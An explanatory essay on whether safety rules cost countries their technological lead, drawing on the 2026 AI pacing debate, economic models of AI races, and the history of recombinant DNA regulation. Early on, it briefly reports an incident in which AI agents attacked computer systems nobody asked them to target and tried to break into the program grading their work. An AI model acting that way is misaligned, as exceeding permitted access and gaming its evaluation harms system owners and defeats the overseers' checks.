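# Did safety and ethics constraints slow past technology programs relative to their rivals?

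## What does it mean to say that restraint costs a country its lead?

Governments and companies sometimes hold a technology back for safety or ethical reasons by requiring approvals, forbidding some kinds of work, withholding money or refusing exports. A common objection is that rivals will not do the same, so the careful party falls behind and less careful ones develop the technology anyway. In the United States this has become one of the main arguments against regulating artificial intelligence, with China as the rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the argument's spread to technology executives and investors. One of them, Marc Andreessen, wrote in an essay against AI safety rules that Chinese global dominance was the greatest single risk of AI.

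### The dispute of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how they might go wrong, but that by 2026 an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

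The plan had three steps. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever other companies did. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, highlights a passage on China in which Amodei proposes that democracies slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. He did not propose giving up the American lead. He warned that if democracies slowed any further, China could "militarily dominate democracies", and its developers would run the same risks that American ones were trying to avoid.

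President Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails, but not if they would lose the United States its edge. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk sided with Amodei. Trump and Amodei both want to keep China from taking the lead, but they disagree about whether the United States has any lead to spare.

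The case against slowing is strongest when it concerns safety as well as power. A country that slows alone may only change who builds the dangerous system, and Amodei's own view of Chinese developers is a reason to fear that change. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, adds a commercial argument. A country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models (models that anyone may download and modify) that everyone else builds on, and Leavy thinks that inspections, release tests and recall powers would hurt the United States on both counts. Leavy says China already leads in open-weight models, but it gained that lead before anyone had adopted Amodei's plan, so the lead can't be an example of what the plan would do.

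David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied that executives who want to slow down can simply agree to do so. But a company that slows down alone worries about its competitors for the same reason Trump worries about China. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators and left the limits on speed to a joint agreement.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the China Question* that the United States can regulate without waiting for China, because much regulation deals with harm at home. The United States had no reason to delay the Clean Air Act until China passed a similar law, since cleaner air benefits Americans whatever China does. Libel and fraud committed with AI also cause harm at home. Sunstein would let a federal commission build on the laws that already cover them, and perhaps extend those laws to cybersecurity.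 Even with greenhouse gases, which cause global harm, a country that cuts its own emissions gets part of the benefit.

Sunstein attaches three provisos: the commission must protect against serious domestic risks, must not stifle desirable innovation, and must not endanger US interests. A rule against AI-driven cyberattacks would be a bad one if it also held back AI that defends against them. The last two provisos take for granted an answer to most of what the other side disputes. Matt Reardon, in a comment under the essay, granted that some rules are worth having regardless of competition, and said that the actual dispute is over rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risks. Those rules directly affect frontier development, where the winner may take everything. Sunstein's argument is a good answer to anyone who opposes all AI regulation because of China, but a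 much weaker one to someone who opposes limits on how fast AI is developed.

### Three assumptions behind deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts the goal of national security and identifies three assumptions that would have to be true for deregulation to serve it. First, a short period of fast, unregulated development must produce a lead that rivals cannot soon erase. Second, rules must slow innovation enough to matter in the race. (Abiri confusingly calls this the "low drag assumption", although it assumes that regulation causes a lot of drag.) Third, reaching the frontier first must add more to a country's security than fast, lightly governed deployment takes away.

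Abiri rejects all three and gives the strongest figures against the first. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to diffusion, the spread of a leader's results to followers as costs fall, developers release their models, researchers change jobs, and secrets leak.

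These figures are nearly two years old, and the gap in exam scores is small partly because the top models already score close to the highest mark they can reach. If a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by dropping safeguards to extend it, but it also has very little room to slow down under Amodei's view that democracies should slow by no more than the size of their lead.

Abiri's evidence on drag is more mixed than the verdict. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, waited about six months while Chinese regulators completed a mandatory security assessment. Abiri uses the case to show that China regulates too, but it also shows that a rule can delay a developer in a fast-moving field. Abiri concedes that poorly designed rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. On security, Abiri also concedes that a year of superiority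 might be worth the sacrifice if it brought something decisive, such as a breakthrough in defense, but thinks it more likely that rivals would have the same dangerous capabilities months later.

### Four conditions

Abiri's three assumptions have no separate place for what a constraint does to the rival. With that added, the claim that restraint costs a country its lead comes to four conditions:

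1. The constraint slows the program.
2. It slows the rival less.
3. The resulting gap lasts.
4. The gap changes who gains or who is secure.

A past case supports the claim only if it meets all four conditions. A case that fails the third may still show that restraint set the country back, but the country regained its position.

It is easy to overrate a claim that depends on several conditions. Someone who gives each of four conditions a 70 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold should give the whole claim about 24 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But a one-in-four chance of military domination by a rival would still be a very serious objection to any rule.

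The fourth condition is the one people skip most often. A lead can be in time, measured performance or market share, and a country may have one without the others. Bauschard asks which capabilities the leader is ahead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model at difficult mathematics, for example, while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. For Bauschard, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. Drawing on a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could backfire, because Beijing might think it was running out of time to move against Taiwan and act sooner.

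### Absolute and relative slowdown

A constraint causes an absolute slowdown if the program would have progressed faster without it. The relative slowdown is how much more the constraint delays the program than it delays a rival's. If it delays the country's own program by *s* months and the rival's by *r* months, where *r* may be zero, the relative slowdown is *s* − *r* months. A country that would have led by *L* months now leads by *L* − (*s* − *r*) months.

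Suppose a country leads its rival by ten months and adopts a rule that delays its own developers by six. If the rival works independently, the rule doesn't delay it, so *r* is zero and the lead shrinks to four months. If the rival gets most of its ideas by copying the leader, the rule might also delay the rival by five months, which leaves a lead of nine. If the rule drives engineers abroad and speeds the rival up by three months, *r* is −3 and the lead shrinks to one month.

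Much of the argument over AI is about the value of *r*. Amodei's limit, to slow by no more than the lead, is the right one if *r* is zero. The essay *America First* is more hopeful. It suggests, while calling the idea speculation, that holding back American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too, so the United States might pace itself alone and stay ahead. OpenAI has warned that development will move to wherever oversight is lightest, which would make *r* negative. An agreement that bound both the United States and China would raise *r* directly. American and Chinese delegations discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*), but the aim was to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models, which need not slow either country. Formal models of races also include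 how each side adjusts its own caution to the other's, which this sum leaves out.

### How to estimate what a constraint cost

Both kinds of slowdown are measured against what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled one of OpenAI's, Sacks posted that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies and that China would obviously not have done the same. Abiri, who quotes the post, replies that China had imposed binding rules on generative AI in 2023. Both countries therefore had rules while the American lead was shrinking.

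Abiri makes a similar slip in the other direction by citing a figure showing that British financial firms which completed testing in a regulator's "sandbox" drew 6.6 times as much investment as their peers outside it. Firms able to finish such a program were probably stronger to begin with.

Difference-in-differences is a method for making such comparisons fairer. It compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change over the same period in a group that is not. Suppose a country restricts a technology and its output rises from 100 to 120, while output in a comparable country with no restriction rises from 100 to 150 over the same years. Output grew by 20 units in the first country and 50 in the second, so the estimated loss of output from the rule is 30 units. The method uses changes because countries seldom start at the same level. If the restricted country had gone from 80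 to 100, it would have finished 50 units behind, but 20 units of that gap would have existed before the rule.

The estimate is accurate only if output in both countries would have risen by the same amount without the rule, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Suppose the unrestricted country also doubled its research grants in those years, and the grants alone added 20 units. The rule then reduced output by 10 units, not the estimated 30. A change in demand can also inflate the estimate. If customers in the restricted country bought less because of a recession, the lost sales would be wrongly counted as an effect of the rule. The estimate can also be too low. If the restricted country raised its own funding to compensate for the rule, and this added 15 units, the rule by itself reduced output by 45.

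The rule may also have affected the comparison country. If 15 of that country's 50 units came from firms that left the restricted country, both countries would have reached 135 without the rule. The restricted country is then 15 units below where it would have been and 30 behind its rival, so 30 is the correct figure for the relative slowdown but twice the absolute one.

Careful analysts check whether the two countries followed similar trends before the rule, add more comparison countries, and track funding and demand separately. This is hard to do for national technology programs because there may be only one country with the rule and one serious rival.

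### Kinds of constraint

The effect of a constraint also depends on where in a program it acts. Under prior approval, a developer must wait for official permission before going ahead. The wait slows the program, and an unpredictable wait slows it more because investors cannot plan around it. Practice can shorten the wait. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models got through the filing process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. A ban stops the work within a country's borders. It gives specialists the strongest reason to leave, and lifting it later does not bring them back at once. A funding limit leaves the work legal but withdraws public money, so a field that relies on government grants may stall while one with private backers continues.

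An export limit is meant to slow the buyer without restricting development at home, so its aim is to make *r* larger than *s*. The exporter still gives up sales and some of the revenue that pays for research. Amodei wants this constraint alongside the slowdown. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Amodei had earlier called such sales the real risk to American leadership, in reply to critics who feared that state AI laws would hand China the lead.

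Review before use, such as testing a weapon before an army fields it, allows development to continue and delays only deployment. If the reviewers find a fault that would have been expensive to repair later, the program may even end up better off than it would have been without the review.

Proposals for AI mix these kinds and add others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the best-known state bills, from California and New York, include a requirement that the largest companies disclose what they have told their models to do and not to do. In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five, including risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.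 A disclosure requirement means some paperwork for a developer and may reveal some of its secrets. A speed limit that works is an absolute slowdown by design, so the first of the four conditions holds from the start and only the other three are in dispute.

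## When do models of technology races predict that caution loses?

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races in which each side decides how careful to be based on what it expects the other to do. A model can show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true of AI or any past technology.

### Racing to the Precipice

Most later models build on or respond to the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner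 that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. If the cut lets it win in a rival's place, its expected gain is its safety level times the enmity, *e*. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* among *n* equally placed teams. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals µ/(*e* × *n*). With µ at 1, two teams with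 an enmity of 1 choose a safety of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five such teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. If there are two teams and their enmity is 0.5, both take full precautions.

A higher µ makes ability count for more and corner-cutting for less. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
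|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay ahead. More teams can lower the risk in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because a weak and reckless team seldom beats many rivals.

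In the last two columns, the most capable team always wins, though competition makes it less safe. Caution loses only if the leader insists on more safety than it would choose in equilibrium. For example, if two bitter enemies have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, and both know this, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without losing. Its score is then 1.1, which the rival cannot beat even with no precautions. If the leader insists on 0.6, its score drops to 0.9, and the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.2. The chance of disaster then rises from 60 percent to a little over 80 percent.

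At full enmity, the leader can devote to safety an amount exactly equal to its lead, which is Amodei's limit. At half that enmity, it can devote twice as much, up to complete safety, because the rival would rather see a careful leader succeed than win recklessly itself.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety always slows a team down, that one team's caution never slows another team's work, and that a single race settles everything. In effect, the model assumes that the four conditions hold. It also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this means the disaster harms all teams equally. If the harm fell mostly on whoever caused it, a team would have a better reason to let a reckless rival go first.

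### Luck and the size of the gap

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the model to states and add luck. The state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and the size of its advantage depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins about 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73 percent when it is 5 and 98 percent when it is 20. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains a state very little, so both states stay careful. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

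Luck also changes the result about whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States with this knowledge may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In the main simulation, open knowledge is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they didn't have, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Because the case was chosen to illustrate their model, it doesn't test the model, but it does show that a country can race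 to catch a rival that is actually behind. They also find that if one state minds a disaster less than the other and cuts corners, the more careful state lowers its own standards in response.

In these models each state chooses once, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait and learn how to use a technology safely before deploying it. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close enough to have a chance of winning will gamble on a version it doesn't yet understand. If that laggard catches up, the shared risk falls because it can compete without gambling. A leader that widens its lead may therefore make the race more dangerous by turning a cautious equal into a laggard willing to gamble, although a laggard that is far enough behind gives up.

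A leader may also be able to trade for a rival's restraint. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of winning are high, it holds only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

### Short races and long ones

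*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how the distance to the prize affects a technology race. Teams work through a series of rounds, earning a little in each, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Unsafe teams work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Teams tend to imitate whichever teams are doing better, rather than calculate an equilibrium, and the model tracks which behavior spreads.

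If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, they finish a 100-round race in about 67 rounds. When the prize is near, the income from each round matters little compared with the prize. If every team is unsafe, each earns 1.5 times as much per round as it would if all were safe, unless a setback occurs. Safety is therefore better for the whole group when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the entire prize, so unsafe behavior spreads unless the chance of a setback is at least 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent.

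When the risk from carelessness is between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off if all teams were careful, but careful teams lose and others stop imitating them. A safety rule helps only in this range. Below 33 percent, it would slow teams down when speed is useful, and above 78 percent, teams are careful without it. With more than two teams, the upper limit rises, and the range in which caution spreads without a rule disappears. Copying the other team's last move often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it doesn't keep teams careful in a short race.

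In a long race, the income from each round outweighs the distant prize. When the chance of a setback is 60 percent, reckless teams dominate short races and careful teams dominate long ones. Teams in a long race can even be too cautious, if the risk is low and faster work would benefit everyone. Someone who expects superintelligence within a year or two is describing a short race. The other kind of victory that Leavy describes is supplying the world's open-weight models. That contest looks more like a long race, since there are sales and users to win or lose every year.

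In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues let safe teams give up some of their own speed to punish an unsafe team by slowing it down or to reward another safe team by speeding it up. An export control resembles the punishment in this model. Punishment reduces recklessness under a wider range of conditions than rewards do. It can work even when the punisher loses as much speed as the target, while a reward needs to give the recipient more speed than the giver loses. But strong punishment, unlike rewards, also suppresses fast work when the risk is low and speed would benefit everyone. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment suits technologies already known to be very risky.

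### Why a firm might ask for rules

In most of the models covered so far, a competitor's caution helps its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds conditions under which one firm's caution makes the others more cautious too. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm just as hard if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

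If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, though, its competitors face less pressure and should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. In the subtraction *s* − *r*, the rival's delay *r* is then above zero even though no firm is copying another. A law that binds every firm can have the same effect when nobody would believe the firms' own promises, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests that some firms may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". That would explain why a company might race and lobby for rules at the same time, but it gives little reason to expect a foreign rival outside the law's reach to slow down.

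The result also depends on the kind of rule. In this model, limiting computing power doesn't always reduce risk. When there are few competitors, more resources can lower the risk because each firm spends part of them on safety.

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the outcome depends crucially on whether each firm can see what the other is doing. Two firms develop a technology, and either can stop permanently and keep earning from what it has built. Each further step raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' earnings. Suppose that, with its rival standing still, another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster. The firm would continue. If the chance of disaster rose to 3 percent, it would prefer to stop, as long as its rival stopped too.

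If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where each would prefer to stop if the other did, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may go on until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, disaster is certain. This is a reason to value outside evaluators like those Amodei has promised to admit, if they can tell rivals quickly and credibly that a company has slowed down.

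*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. In the model, the winner gains so much that the fear of coming second leaves no value in waiting.

### A leader eight months ahead

Most of these models assume that each competitor makes its own progress, and much depends on that assumption. Suppose a country leads its rival by eight months and loses two months of progress a year to safety reviews.

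If the rival works independently and has no such reviews, it gains two months every year. The lead shrinks to six months after one year and four months after two. It is gone after four years, and after five years the rival is two months ahead.

Now suppose the rival advances only by copying and always needs eight months to reproduce the leader's work. It can't move faster than the leader, so the reviews slow both countries and the lead stays at eight months. The performance gap narrows only once, from eight months of progress at the old pace to about 6.7, because the leader now takes a year to do what used to take it ten months.

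Real rivals fall in between. If three-quarters of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and that part slows as much as the leader does, the rival loses 1.5 months a year. The lead then shrinks by half a month a year and lasts 16 years. If half the rival's progress comes from copying, the lead lasts 8 years.

Those longer figures probably favor the leader too much. As the rival gets closer, it has less left to copy, and a rival with good researchers can turn to original work when the leader slows down. Copying may also help a rival less than people suppose. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. That was a large gain, but Soviet scientists still had to do much of the work themselves, and an American safety review would not have delayed that part.

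Followers sometimes have reasons to wait. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition*, firms may deploy too early in order to be first to market, but a firm may also wait so that it can learn from a rival's experiments at no risk to itself. If the leader delays its release, such a follower has to wait longer too. If safety reviews delay only the release, while the leader's researchers keep working on the next model, the leader may lose sales but its technical lead can grow.

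## Did rules on genetic engineering drive biotechnology abroad?

In models of technology races, a careful leader can stay ahead if its caution also slows its rival. The history of biotechnology offers several tests of this, because scientists and governments set limits on the field early, and those limits varied by country.

The restraint began with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. If they put a human gene into bacteria, for example, the bacteria may produce a human protein such as insulin. In the early 1970s, some of the method's inventors worried that it could also produce new germs.

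### Asilomar and the American guidelines

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned Berg to object, and the laboratory dropped the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that put genes from animal viruses into bacteria.

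About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume recombinant DNA experiments under safety precautions. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that about five years of disputes in Congress, the courts and town meetings followed. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American medical research. In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that set four levels of containment, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous. Only researchers with federal money had to follow them, so private companies were exempt. NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978.

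Berg's laboratory lost its lead in gene cloning because it was cautious, but the lead passed to other researchers in the United States. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz had made the DNA she needed by 1972 and might have become the first person to clone a gene, but she sterilized the material instead. The next year Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned genes using bacterial DNA. Stanford applied for a patent on their method, and in 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies.

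European scientists worried more about falling further behind the Americans than about American research losing ground. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague suggest that the Americans would go on exploring their first results while the moratorium kept everyone else out. The European Molecular Biology Organization then worked to align European rules with American ones so that neither side would be at a disadvantage. Britain had set up its own committee of experts within days of Berg's letter. By 1984 the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Switzerland and West Germany all had guidelines, and the American ones were the most liberal. The pause and the guidelines therefore meet the first condition, since they slowed American research, but not the second, since America's rivals slowed down too.

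### The race to make insulin

One famous experiment did move abroad because of the guidelines. Walter Gilbert at Harvard and Howard Goodman at UCSF were both trying to clone the natural human insulin gene, which required a P4 laboratory. Gilbert took a team to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, where researchers had to change all their clothes and shower on the way in and out. In an interview for the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, Gilbert said the team worked there for a month and failed. Porton Down offered the strictest containment there was, so Gilbert did not go abroad for laxer safety standards.

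Boyer preferred to avoid P4 work. Genentech hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict because it carried no unknown animal or viral DNA. By September 1978 the company had bacteria making human insulin. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy had changed the plan. The rules thus slowed two American universities and helped an American company that found a way around them. A chapter in *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) instead attributes Genentech's success to its goals and strategy, which differed from those of a university department. Both explanations could be right, and no foreign rival gained in either.

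The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the next regulator, approved the genetically engineered insulin in 1982 after five months, when the average drug took 31.5 months. These figures come from *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (2025), an article by the Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy group that favors genetic engineering.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Cambridge, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went further than NIH. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, some of its biologists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. The city council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. A board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor, studied the question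 and recommended that the work resume under extra safeguards.

Cambridge's ordinance of February 1977 banned P4 work and applied the NIH guidelines, with some additions, to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, including those of private companies. Time's *Doomsday* called the standards "only slightly more strict" than NIH's, but scientists in Cambridge thought the difference mattered. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) quotes a letter in which the Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that the ordinance forbade work at MIT that NIH allowed. The city's health commissioner conceded that many biologists felt "severely handicapped" compared with colleagues elsewhere. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space at MIT, in New York or farther away until the university finished its laboratory.

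When news leaked that Biogen planned to build in Cambridge, McKibben (1980) recalled in *The Gene-Splicers Return* that many people had also feared the city had scared off the new companies. Biogen's founders, several of them from Harvard and MIT, had put its headquarters in Switzerland and planned laboratories in several countries so that no single government could stop its work. But its American advisers insisted on being close to the two universities. An executive in Geneva acknowledged that Cambridge had stricter rules than other American cities but still preferred it, because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while the surrounding towns were uncertain.

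Biogen's inquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its own ordinance in 1978. The company helped the city write a new ordinance rather than take advantage of the mistake. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to have its permit reviewed from scratch every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city could then have shut. The council passed the new ordinance in 1981.

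Another young company, Genetics Institute, met opposition in a city that had no ordinance. It first chose a building in neighboring Somerville, where two hundred residents came to a meeting, the city wouldn't grant a permit, and officials considered banning the work entirely. The company tried Boston next, met more protests, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry by making it predictable. Venture capitalists would pay for scientists but not for buildings, so companies needed bank loans, and banks wanted to know that neighbors would not block a laboratory halfway through construction. Lenders and landlords asked the city for proof that a company had passed its review. The state's biotechnology trade group later urged other towns to copy the Cambridge ordinance, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules. By 2000, more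 than 40 companies were working with recombinant DNA in Cambridge (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000, *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*).

This is good evidence that firm rules are better for business than an open dispute, but weaker evidence that they are better than having neither rules nor a dispute. The companies that left records in Cambridge are the ones that chose to locate there, and most of them wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, whatever the rules were. California's experience makes it even harder to credit regulation. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid public demands for rules, and Cetus put its laboratories in Emeryville to get away from Berkeley. When Emeryville passed rules as well, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. In 1982 the *New York Times* attributed the industry's faster early growth in California to looser regulation.

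The Boston area and California both became leading centers of biotechnology. The Cambridge rules probably helped the city compete with Somerville and made little lasting difference to its competition with California. They delayed university research by some months, so the first condition is met, and California was slowed less for a while. The third condition is not met, because the Boston area later had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

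### How regulation compared with money and skills

By the early 1980s the rival that worried American politicians was Japan. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recalls the fear that Japan would seize the industry if America "dropped the ball". The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, compared the United States with Japan and the four European countries in 1984. In OTA's *Framework for Analysis*, a chapter of that study, analysts sorted ten influences on a country's commercial position by importance:

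| Importance | Influences |
|---|---|
| Most | Financing and taxes; government research funding; trained people |
| Moderate | Health, safety and environmental rules; patents and trade secrets; ties between universities and industry |
| Least | Antitrust law; trade and technology transfer; government targeting of the industry; public perception |

The analysts thought that strict rules might discourage companies from developing products but might also make the public more willing to accept the technology.

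Evidence from the six countries supports the middle ranking. Switzerland had the most liberal rules on new drugs, and the United States was stricter than any of the four European countries, which should have let European companies reach their home markets sooner. Yet European companies were moving more slowly. Most were large, established firms that hesitated to invest, and their countries' tax laws did little to encourage venture capital. In the United States, investors had funded more than 100 new biotechnology companies since 1976, and the federal government spent $511 million on basic research in the field in 1983.

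OTA's ranking was a judgment rather than a measurement, made when only a few products had reached the market. The analysts expected Japan to be the main competitor, even though it had the strictest rules of the six, because it had long experience with industrial fermentation and its government was paying for commercial development. The United States still led in 1991, according to a second OTA study that Eisner described in *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology*, though OTA warned about financing, patents and regulatory delay.

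### Hoechst's insulin plant

West Germany better supports the claim that restraint slows an industry. The chemical company Hoechst had made insulin from animals in Frankfurt since 1923. In 1984, two years after the FDA approved Genentech's human insulin, Hoechst announced plans to make its own with engineered bacteria. It needed permission for each of the project's three stages. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* reported that the state authorities approved the second stage, then reversed their decision after environmental groups objected. West Germany had no binding law on such factories, so the requirements for approval were uncertain.

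In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building the plant. The judges held that nobody could build or run a plant that used gene technology until parliament had specifically allowed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. Parliament passed a gene technology law in 1990, but approval still took years. The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994) reported that the authorities had approved the $66.8 million plant after considering the latest application for more than two years. Production began in 1998, fourteen years after the announcement.

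Hoechst's rival Eli Lilly, which had licensed Genentech's work, sold engineered insulin throughout Hoechst's delay, and by the late 1980s so did another rival, the Danish company Novo. Denmark had passed a gene technology law in 1986, so it seems unlikely that regulation as such held Hoechst back. Hoechst lost years because it went ahead without settled rules, which Biogen had insisted on before it built in Cambridge.

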